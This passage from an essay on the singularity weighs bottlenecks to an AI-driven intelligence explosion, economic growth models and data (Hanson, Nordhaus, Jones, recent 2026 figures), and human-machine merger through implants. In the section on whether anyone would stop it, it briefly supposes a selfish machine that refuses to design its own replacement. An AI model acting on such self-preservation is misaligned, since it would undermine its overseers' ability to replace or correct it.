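Even if most of AI research went much faster, a slow part could limit overall progress. Thorstad notes that if nine tenths of an algorithm can run faster but the last tenth cannot, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. The same limit applies to research if every task is indispensable, but the limit is higher if researchers can partly substitute one kind of work for another. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli assumes, automating nine tenths of the tasks could raise research output up to about 370-fold, given unlimited AI labour.

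The ceiling also rises as AI takes over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that only people could do before. At that rate, the remaining human work shrinks more than fast enough for an explosion. But the estimate assumes that AI research resembles METR's test tasks, which are tidier than most real work. If the remaining work is mainly setting goals and judging unclear results, automation could slow long before the last few per cent.

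A more serious bottleneck may be the computers needed for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether more thinking can make up for less computing, and got opposite answers from two models. In their main model, thinking easily replaces computing, so an explosion is plausible. In the other, experiments must grow with the largest AI models to stay useful, and thinking can replace almost none of the computing. Adding researchers without adding computers would then do little to speed up progress.

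Eth and Davidson reply that researchers can often learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. Eth and Davidson add that AI systems doing research could design and choose experiments better, and so learn more from each one. But if experiments have to grow with the largest models, this advantage would not last. If AI systems needed half as many experiments, the advantage would be gone once each experiment doubled in size. Tadepalli's 49 per cent figure doesn't take this bottleneck into account, because the model leaves out computing for experiments.

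Training also takes time, currently three months or more for some of the largest models. If every generation took three months to train and brought the same percentage improvement, growth would be exponential but would never explode. Companies might avoid the wait by using efficiency gains to shorten training, or by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how far these methods can go.

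Finally, a million AI researchers may not be able to divide the work between them. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that this could delay a singularity even after AI has automated all research. Someone has to split a problem into parts, coordinate the work and combine the results, and some steps cannot begin until others are finished. In the model above, this would mean a low λ. Nobody has measured λ at this scale, because nobody has yet put millions of AI researchers to work on one research programme.

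### Would the machines get better at everything else?

An explosion in the ability to do AI research would matter much less if it brought no other abilities with it. Chalmers therefore requires the self-amplifying ability to go along with others that people care about, such as doing science or waging war. He says how closely these abilities are connected is a substantive open question.

The AI researcher François Chollet doubts that a machine can increase its intelligence on its own. In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he argues that intelligence develops in a particular body, environment and culture, and that a better brain by itself achieves little. Most of what people can do, he says, comes from tools and knowledge that civilisation has built up over many generations. Science also improves its own tools, yet in his view it advances at a roughly constant pace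 despite exponentially growing resources.

However, AI models learn from what civilisation has written down and use the same software tools and computers as human researchers, so they are not isolated brains. AI research also suits them unusually well, because they can change a program, run it and quickly see whether it works. Mathematics is similar now that computers can check proofs. Chollet's objection therefore has less force in these two fields than it did in 2017. It is still a good reason to expect slower progress in biology, where experiments are slow and costly, and AI's recent results in mathematics are not evidence against that.

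The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the use of those products by people and organisations. They expect the effects on society to take decades, because organisations change slowly even when technology changes quickly. This is a weak objection to the feedback loop itself, since an AI company can use a new model in its own research almost immediately, but a stronger one to the idea that an intelligence explosion inside a few companies would quickly transform everything outside them.

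Thorstad complains that defenders of the singularity retreat to weaker versions when challenged, according to the summary of *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety interview recorded in late 2025. Some recent versions are weaker. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as compressing years of AI progress into months or less, and they allow that machines may become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before they become superhuman in general. This version is easier to defend and to test than the one Thorstad attacked. But such an explosion would not by itself produce the minds Chalmers describes, which are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

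### Would anyone stop it?

Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is what would most likely prevent a singularity. People might decide not to build the machines, or the machines might decide not to build their successors. Good (1962) had already noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

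People could also try to slow an explosion without stopping it. Eth and Davidson compare this to the COVID pandemic, when governments imposed restrictions as infections rose and relaxed them as infections fell, which kept the spread near the point between growth and decline. If governments adjusted restrictions on AI in the same way, progress could stay roughly exponential even though the technology would allow an explosion.

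The main difficulty is competition between countries. Around 2010, Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point whether their government would try to prevent an intelligence explosion. They agreed it would not, because another country might then produce one first. Chan and colleagues now propose international agreements to limit the pace of AI progress, along with research into how countries could check each other's compliance.

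## What economists look for and what they find

An intelligence explosion could happen inside a few AI companies while the rest of the world changed little. Economists would look for its effects in output, the value of all goods and services produced, and especially in how long output takes to double. A much shorter doubling time would be evidence of a new stage only if "stage" means a period of faster change.

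### Growth in separate modes

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known economic case for a further stage. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides two million years of world output into three growth modes: hunting (including foraging), farming and industry. Output grows exponentially within each mode until a faster one takes over. Hanson also treated the growth of the largest animal brains as an earlier mode.

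| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold |

If the next mode were faster than industry by one of these three factors, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, it would grow about seven-million-fold in a year. Hanson thought a transition was likely within a century if the pattern held. He suggested that each mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, which would explain why people did not industrialise in the Stone Age.

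Hanson's forecast rests on very little evidence. He had 54 data points, but a forecast of the next transition depends on how many have already occurred, and economic history supplies only two. The third comes from brain size, which Hanson concedes is not obviously comparable to output. The data are also weaker than they look, because economists derived output for most of the series from population estimates, only two of which cover the time before 10,000 BC.

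Hanson's second model fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. It gives industry a doubling time of 15 years and adds a mode between farming and industry with a doubling time of 58 years. The next doubling time could then be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. Doubling every four years means growth of 19 per cent a year, which would be astonishing but is roughly a hundred times slower than the forecast in weeks.

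The model Hanson preferred, with a 6.3-year doubling time, predicted that industry would overtake the older modes in 2020, when growth should have been halfway between the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.7 per cent a year. World output has instead grown by 3 to 4 per cent in most years since 2000. This is a bigger problem for the 6.3-year figure than for the idea of modes, because Hanson had warned that the model was poor at timing. With data only up to 1900, it put the same transition in about 2060. In a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

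### Nordhaus's tests

Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus asked how an approaching singularity would affect ordinary economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he considered two ways rapid progress in computing could speed up the whole economy.

One way growth could accelerate is through demand. Total output growth is the average of growth in each sector, weighted by how much people spend on it. Suppose that information goods make up 5 per cent of spending and grow by 20 per cent a year, while everything else grows by 1 per cent. Total growth is then about 2 per cent. If falling prices lead people to spend half their money on information goods, total growth rises above 10 per cent. But if people spend a smaller share on them as they get cheaper, total growth slows. Nordhaus found no shift in spending large enough to accelerate growth. Although computers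 are everywhere, information technology still makes up less than 5 per cent of US output.

The other mechanism works through supply, as machines replace workers. It depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which is the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is above 1, capital can replace labour so easily that output can grow without limit even if the number of workers stays the same. If it is below 1, the shortage of workers eventually limits output. For example, if capital and labour start out equally important and effective capital rises a thousandfold, output rises about 96-fold at an elasticity of 1.25, but less than twofold at 0.5.

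*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes Nordhaus's simulation. In the simulation, the elasticity is 1.25 and technology makes capital 10 per cent more effective each year. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant, because capital accounts for a growing share of production.

Nordhaus derived several signs that should appear in the data if this were happening. The table lists six of them, taken from *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper. The last column uses the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which has updated some of the tests as of July.

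| Expected sign | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent | Rising, but about a century away | Still rising; "strong evidence" |
| Capital goods become very cheap | Prices falling slowly, except for computers | Not included |
| Capital grows faster than output | It was growing slightly more slowly | Left out as ambiguous |
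| Information makes up most of the capital stock | Rising, but more than a century away | Rising; "mild" to "strong" evidence |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | Not included |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The two tests that pointed toward one implied a date around 2100 or later. That date is weak evidence, because he got it by extending slow trends, which a singularity would speed up. People in the forum discussion also objected that the data covered a short period and that the model made strong assumptions. The tests on productivity and wages are more persuasive, because they showed only that no acceleration had begun.

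The Stanford team now tracks twelve indicators. As of July, it rated two as strong evidence for a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence" overall. The neutral indicators include growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity (the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain).

The two indicators rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, have only continued old upward trends. Neither shows that its trend has become steeper. They rate as strong because the team compares each indicator with simulations centred on its 2010 level, so a continuing upward trend will eventually score as strong evidence. The team chose this method deliberately, because a trend that lasts long enough could also transform the economy.

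The problem with Nordhaus's fourth test is different: capital could rise or fall relative to output as an economy automates. It could rise at first, if machines multiply before they raise output much, but fall once the economy is highly automated and each machine produces more. The Stanford team therefore left the test out, and Nordhaus's negative result on it should count for little.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

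Economists who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth mostly rely on an observation that William Baumol made in 1967. When productivity rises quickly in one sector, such as farming, that sector's products become cheap and its share of the economy shrinks. Slow sectors, such as many services, then make up more of the economy and hold back overall growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this "cost disease" to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treat production as a set of essential tasks, so the tasks that improve most slowly limit growth.

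If Xᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done and all tasks have equal weight, output is

Y = (average of Xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output is the harmonic mean of the tasks. Suppose that every task starts at 1, so output is also 1, and machines then do nine tenths of the tasks in unlimited amounts. Those tasks now contribute nothing to the average of 1/Xᵢ. The last tenth contributes 0.1, so output is 1/0.1, or 10. No further improvement in the automated tasks can raise it above that.

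This assumes that workers stay where they are. If everyone replaced by a machine moves to the last tenth, ten times as many people work there and output rises a hundredfold.

| Share of tasks in unlimited supply | Output if workers stay | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 | 4 |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 100 |
| 99 per cent | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 per cent | No limit | No limit |

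The answer also depends heavily on σ. If workers stay in their current tasks and output of nine tenths of tasks becomes unlimited, total output rises only about 2.2-fold when σ is 0.25, but 10,000-fold when σ is 0.8. A tenfold or hundredfold gain would also transform the world if it came within a few years. Weak links limit how much partial automation can raise output, but its effects could still be large and fast.

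Machines have been taking over tasks for more than two centuries, yet US growth has stayed at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Jones discusses this puzzle in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) and in the journal version of the essay. One of Aghion and colleagues' examples helps to explain it. In that example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and growth stays steady. Workers do an ever smaller share of the tasks but still receive about two thirds of all income in the long run, because the few things that only people can do become very valuable.

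Charles Jones notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as a computer had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute. This is good evidence about computers as tools, but weaker evidence about AI that can also decide what to compute. Jones accepts that growth could accelerate if machines came to do nearly everything.

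### What infinite output would require

Aghion and colleagues also ask when growth would accelerate without limit. They distinguish two cases. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite on every date. In the second, output becomes infinite on a particular date, so the model must break down before then, as with the hyperbolas above.

The first kind can occur if machines do all the work of producing goods. Output is then proportional to the number of machines, and people can invest part of it in more machines. With fixed technology, output grows exponentially. If technology makes each machine steadily more productive, the growth rate keeps rising.

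Infinite output requires another loop, in which a bigger economy also produces ideas faster. In a simple version, the number of workers is fixed and people invest a constant share of output in machines. Output is proportional to A × K^α, where A is the level of technology and K the stock of machines, and technology improves at the rate K^b × A^φ. The exponents α and b express how much machines contribute to producing goods and ideas. The exponent φ is negative if ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Output becomes infinite in finite time if

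b > (1 − α)(1 − φ)

This version can produce an explosion without complete automation because it sets the elasticity of substitution between machines and people at exactly 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the tasks left to people eventually stop the explosion.

The best-known evidence on φ comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that the effective number of US researchers had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had not risen at all. Research effort has to double about every 13 years to keep growth constant. For the whole economy, they estimate that 1 − φ is about 3.1. If machines contribute a third of the production of goods, so that α is 1/3, the right-hand side is about 2.1. Since b cannot exceed 1, even fully automated research would not make output explode. It would explode if α also rose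 above roughly 0.68.

But for computer chips, 1 − φ is only about 0.2. If every industry improved as easily as chips, explosive growth would require b to be only a little above 0.13. Explosive growth therefore depends partly on whether AI makes the rest of the economy more like the chip industry.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find in *Is Growth Additive?* that total factor productivity tends to rise by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. If it starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, growth is 2 per cent at first but only 1 per cent after fifty years. On this view, part of the apparent decline in research productivity comes from expecting constant percentage growth. But the number of researchers has risen so much that each one still adds less than before. Additive growth also raises the standard for a new growth mode, since percentage growth would normally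 slow gradually.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI made the opposing case in a 2023 review of the arguments. They noted that through most of history, a richer economy could support more people, who then had more ideas. That loop broke when rising incomes no longer led to larger families. AI workers could restore it, because a company can spend its profits on computers to run more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that growth about ten times as fast as today's was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence was unwarranted.

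This argument explains well why the hyperbolic growth of earlier centuries stopped and how it could resume. But it depends on AI that can do nearly all jobs, including physical ones. If a tenth of tasks still needed people, adding AI workers would soon reach the limit shown in the table.

### How much faster, and when

Economists forecast widely different gains from AI because they make different assumptions about how many tasks it will take over. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI could profitably perform within a decade, about 4.6 per cent, by an average cost saving of about 14 per cent. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year with different inputs and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year,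 roughly ten times as much.

Acemoglu's forecast reflects what AI could do when he made it. He based the savings on early experiments with chatbots and left out any effect of AI on science, and AI systems have since taken on far longer and harder tasks. But multiplying the share of tasks affected by the cost savings is still a useful check on larger forecasts. If AI took over half of all tasks and cut their cost by 30 per cent, productivity would rise by about 15 per cent. Over a decade, that would add around 1.4 percentage points a year to growth, a large increase by historical standards but far short of explosive growth.

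The most detailed recent forecast is by Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They first estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, US private business would have lost 87 per cent of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. The main gain comes from handing tasks to machines, which improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do. They got their data on when people automated each task by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, so they call it a "heroic measurement".

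In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation speeds up the discovery of ideas, which in turn speeds up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. This explosion happens only when machines take over the last of the weak links, the tasks that hold back output.

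Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, argues that even the fast scenario is too slow. Growth in that scenario rises to 13 per cent by 2040, but Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation to raise it to at least 30 per cent by then. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the disagreement to weak links. Both sides can accept the same equation and still reach very different forecasts, because one expects the last human tasks to survive for many decades and the other expects AI and robots to take them over soon.

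Epoch AI's 2025 growth model, GATE, is closer to the optimists' view. In GATE, investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Each task has a threshold of computing power above which AI can do it. The model therefore assumes the disputed point that enough computing power eventually removes every weak link.

Investors' spending on AI also implies a forecast of economic growth. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer from the scale of this investment that long-term growth will average about 7 per cent a year, with substantial risk. At that rate output would double in about ten years. Growth that fast could justify the spending, but investors have overestimated new technologies before.

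### The boom so far

Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) reports a projection that spending on AI will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63 per cent of US output a year. Relative to the economy, that would be more than was spent in the railway, motorway or telecommunications booms.

The AI boom's effect on US output has been small. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the US economy would have developed without the surge in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on them exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, the standard measure of a country's output. But about three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, so the surge had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. The rise in share prices, which makes people feel richer and spend more, brought the total to 0.6 per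 cent.

These are effects of demand, since builders and shops sell more while the spending continues. Jason Furman expects the gains to reverse if the boom ends. A new mode of growth would instead require people and machines to produce much more from the same resources. Furman left such productivity gains out of the calculation and describes the signs of them so far as "debatable and not large".

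Hanson's theory predicts that a new mode will exist in a small part of the economy long before it affects the total. AI could be such a part, since sales of AI computing power are growing about 2.5-fold a year. But Hanson also notes that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down when the size of the surrounding economy starts to limit them. Spending on data centres and their equipment already equals about 2.5 per cent of US GDP. If that share doubled every year, it would pass 100 per cent within six years, so either spending growth will slow or the whole economy will have to grow faster.

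The evidence on productivity is mixed. According to Fortune (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. Employers added only 181,000 jobs that year, according to revised figures, while output kept growing at a healthy pace. Brynjolfsson thinks companies are starting to benefit from earlier investments in AI.

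Others doubt that AI explains much of the recent rise in productivity growth. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that a few industries account for most of the improvement since late 2022. Industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth, but this explains little of the overall rise. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that the rise mostly began before generative AI spread, and that most firms use AI little or not at all. They still expect large and lasting effects later. Another group of economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that financial markets react strongly to news about AI, while data on output and jobs show few signs of a broad transformation.

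These statistics may miss some of AI's benefits. GDP counts what people pay for, so a free answer from a chatbot or a proof of a famous conjecture adds almost nothing to it. Flat GDP growth is therefore weak evidence against Vinge's singularity, which depends on superhuman minds, but much stronger evidence against the claim that the economy has already changed pace.

The figures from Stripe look more dramatic. Kahn reports that since January the number of companies formed through Atlas, Stripe's service for incorporating in the US state of Delaware, has more than doubled. New sign-ups to Stripe rose 50 per cent in a year, the largest increase in its history. The typical business that joined in 2026 earned 50 per cent more than the typical 2025 newcomer had at the same stage.

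The rise in revenue is the most interesting of these figures because it suggests that the new firms are doing real business. But Stripe's customers are mostly online businesses, which can benefit from AI sooner than restaurants or builders, and Stripe may also be winning customers from competitors. National data show a smaller change. The number of new one-person firms has risen 20 per cent since 2025, while the formation of larger firms has been roughly flat. Productivity has risen if one person with AI now does work that used to take a small team, but the same numbers could be a sign of economic weakness if people are only starting firms because they can't find jobs.

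### How fast a new mode would have to be

A rise in US growth from 2 to 4 per cent a year would be a historic success, but not a new mode on Hanson's scale. Some forecasters use a lower threshold. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a review of economists' models, cites a forecast in which a doubling of growth rates in rich countries counts as "a transformative effect on growth".

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Growth over ten years | Who expects it |
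|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 35 years | 1.2-fold | The US average for 150 years |
| 2.5 per cent | 28 years | 1.3-fold | Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, by 2075 |
| 7 per cent | 10 years | 2-fold | Wachter and Wachter, from investment |
| 13 per cent | 5.7 years | 3.4-fold | Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, by 2040 |
| 30 per cent | 2.6 years | 14-fold | Bayesian Investor, by 2040 |

The mildest speed-up in either of Hanson's models is about fourfold, from a doubling time of 58 years to one of 15. World output growing at 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years. A fourfold speed-up would cut that to about six years, or growth of about 12 per cent a year.

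Fast growth alone would not establish a new mode of growth. The US economy grew by 17 to 19 per cent a year from 1941 to 1943, as wartime orders put idle factories and workers to use, and then shrank by more than a tenth in 1946. China grew by nearly 10 per cent a year for three decades, largely by adopting methods that richer countries already had. The world cannot grow by catching up with richer economies, so world growth is a better test than any one country's growth. A reasonable standard for a new mode would be world growth above 10 per cent a year for at least a decade.

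A weaker sign could appear much sooner. US labour productivity grew by about 3 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004, during and after the internet boom, and then its growth rate fell by roughly half. Brynjolfsson's figure of 2.7 per cent for 2025 is still no higher than the 1995–2004 average. Growth of 5 per cent a year would be hard to explain as another boom if it lasted several years and continued after spending on data centres had levelled off.

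## What a merger of human and machine would be

If machines come to do most of the world's thinking, people may have little part in what happens next. Advocates see a merger as a way for people to stay involved. The Nation quotes Altman's 2017 warning that humanity could otherwise turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. But "merger" can mean anything from relying on a chatbot to copying a mind into a computer, and in most versions the person and the machine could still be separated.

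### Tools and the extended mind

In the loosest kind of merger, people depend on tools. A driver who follows a phone's directions may get lost without it, but the driver and the phone are still two systems. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts two ways of studying such cases. Researchers in distributed cognition study how people and tools share a task, such as when a crew navigates a ship with charts and instruments. According to the bolder theory of the extended mind, an outside object can become part of one person's mind.

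The philosopher Andy Clark developed this theory with Chalmers in *The Extended Mind* (1998), which discusses players of the computer game Tetris. Players can turn a falling block on the screen in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. They often press the button just to find out whether the block will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, most people would call it thinking, so Clark and Chalmers argue that using the button is thinking too.

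Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and does the same. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They point to four features of his case:

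- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
- He can get the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers regard the last feature as debatable, since people may acquire some beliefs unconsciously. Someone could steal the notebook, but a surgeon could also damage Inga's memory, and she does not lose her beliefs when she falls asleep. On this view, Otto and his notebook form one system, though they allow that his experiences may depend only on his brain.

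Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected in 2001 that something can interact closely with a mind without being part of it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) notes that the mind's boundary is still in dispute, but argues that wherever it lies, anyone who cuts off someone's access to a reasoning aid needs a good justification. For a merger with AI, it matters more that an AI can carry on without its user, whereas Otto's notebook can do nothing without Otto.

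Andy Clark has since applied the theory to generative AI, including in his 2025 article *Extending Minds with Generative AI*. In an interview that Downes (2025) quotes, he says outside information counts as part of the mind if it is properly integrated with what the "bio-core" knows. He expects people to routinely extend their minds with personalised AI.

Otto trusts his notebook automatically, which is a problem for this idea because language models make mistakes and a careful user checks their answers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) therefore describes a well-used language model as "consulted, not extended". A user who stopped checking would be more like Otto, but only by giving up some of their own judgment.

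*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) proposes different criteria: the person and the AI adapt to each other, the AI performs the same function as a mental process, and the two are causally linked. A long-married couple could meet all three. Clark and Chalmers accept that one partner can serve as the other's notebook, but a couple is still two people. Meeting these criteria therefore does not show that a person and an AI have become one.

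It also matters which part of a combined system calls on the other. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes a chatbot that answers questions with the help of a searchable store of Andy Clark's writings. Otto decides when to open his notebook, but here a separate program searches the store and passes the results to the language model. Paul Smart, the lead author, doubts that the store extends the model's mind, because the model could just as well be an extension of the program. Not all of his co-authors agree. Someone who asks a chatbot a question is in Otto's position. But if an AI agent runs a project all day and asks its user only for an occasional decision, the user is more like the notebook.

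### Brain implants in late 2026

Brain–computer interfaces read signals from the brain or send signals to it. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, implanted its first device in a patient in January 2024 and had 21 participants two years later, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). By late November 2026 it had more than thirty. The implant is still experimental, but Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that US regulators have now allowed a pivotal trial, the kind companies use to seek permission to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible.

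Neuralink's device records activity in the parts of the brain that control the hands and arms, and software turns that activity into commands. Paralysed participants have used it to move cursors and type up to 40 words a minute. One fed himself with a robotic arm, and another uses the implant for up to 17 hours a day. The implant does not restore movement or sensation.

Other devices send signals into the nervous system. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve. In 2025 Frank Holz and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that a chip under the retina had meaningfully improved the sight of 26 of the 32 patients they could assess after a year.

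The machine half of such a pair is largely interchangeable. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink took one participant's decoding model and used it for another, keeping 99 per cent of its parameters fixed. The transferred model worked better than the second participant's existing decoder. Users can also switch the implant off and remain the people they were. The person and the implant are linked but remain separate systems. The implant also plays no part in how people reproduce, so it does not create a new unit of selection.

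Some companies want to connect brains to computers without electrodes. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026 and plans to communicate with neurons using molecules and ultrasound. Subsense is developing nanoparticles that would work without surgery. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) describes Kurzweil as an adviser to Subsense. He has long forecast a more ambitious technology, and expects tiny robots to enter the brain through its blood vessels in the 2030s and connect the cortex, its outer layer, to computers in the cloud.

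Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. AI may speed up the research, and Kurzweil's decade, the 2030s, has not yet begun. But a device for healthy people would have to be much safer than one for people who cannot move, and showing that it is takes years of trials. A merger in the early 2030s therefore looks unlikely, though one by the end of the decade is harder to rule out.

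### What a faster link could carry

Musk wants a faster link because he thinks speech and typing are too slow for people to keep up with AI. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) argue that the brain itself is slow. They measure behaviour in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second.

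People process information at a similar rate when the task involves no movement. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, at roughly 12 bits a second. The senses, by contrast, gather about a billion bits a second.

The table compares ordinary activities with several interfaces, including Brainfingers, a non-surgical interface tested in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*. The typing and speech figures assume five characters per word and one bit per character.

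| Activity | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing with Brainfingers | 0.3–0.5 | *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* |
| Handwriting through an implant | 1.5 | Zheng and Meister |
| Typing with Neuralink's implant, at best | 3.3 | Tesla Mag |
| Speaking through an implant, at best | 5 | Zheng and Meister |
| Pointing with Neuralink's implant, best participants | 8–10 or more | Tesla Mag |
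| Pointing with a mouse, in Neuralink's comparison | 8–10 | Tesla Mag |
| Expert typing | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Listening to a talk | 13 | Zheng and Meister |
| Reading | 28–45 | Zheng and Meister |

The best implant users can now point about as well as someone with a mouse. Small differences in pointing rates mean little, because the rates depend on the test (mouse users managed only about 5 to 6 bits a second in the Brainfingers study). Implants therefore help paralysed people greatly but give healthy people no new ability. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second through any link, and that he "could just use a telephone". Their own figures run up to about 50 bits a second, but even that fivefold gain would not let people keep pace with machines that improve a thousandfold.

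The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thinks that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). Jiang adds that the brain may form plans faster than people can express them, though nobody has measured how much faster (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026).

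But an implant that read more brain activity would not necessarily let its user say more. The brain prepares words that people decide not to say, so Jiang argues that users must choose and confirm what they mean, which takes time. Software can save time by predicting the words, but then it supplies some of the content. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, call such creation "midtended", meaning that it lies between what a person intends and what a tool adds.

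Sending more into the brain may not help much either. The implant company Paradromics says the senses already deliver far more than people can respond to. Jiang also doubts that anyone could upload a physical skill. A pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's hands, muscles and way of correcting mistakes, so copying it into another brain would not produce another pianist. The direct transfer of skills would best justify Kurzweil's fifth epoch, but if Jiang is right, people could transfer facts at most. Jiang leaves open whether they could do that.

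However, the limit of 10 bits a second applies to what a person deliberately takes in or expresses, not to communication between parts of the brain. About 200 million nerve fibres join the brain's two halves. Zheng and Meister estimate that a typical neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second, so these fibres could carry about two billion bits a second. After surgeons cut them to treat severe epilepsy, each half can respond to things the other has not seen. A link of similar capacity might therefore make a brain and a machine into one system, even if the person still spoke at the usual speed. By the same estimate, a thousand electrodes, each recording one neuron, would carry only about 10,000 bits a second.

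### Replacing neurons one at a time

In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. In Chalmers's 2010 version, 1 per cent of a man's brain is replaced each month. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so this would mean replacing about 330 a second for more than eight years.

Halfway through the replacement of a brain with chips, nobody could separate a human mind from a machine mind, and taking out the chips would be like a massive stroke. This kind of merger clearly produces one system, but the merger is temporary, because after a hundred months no biological brain is left.

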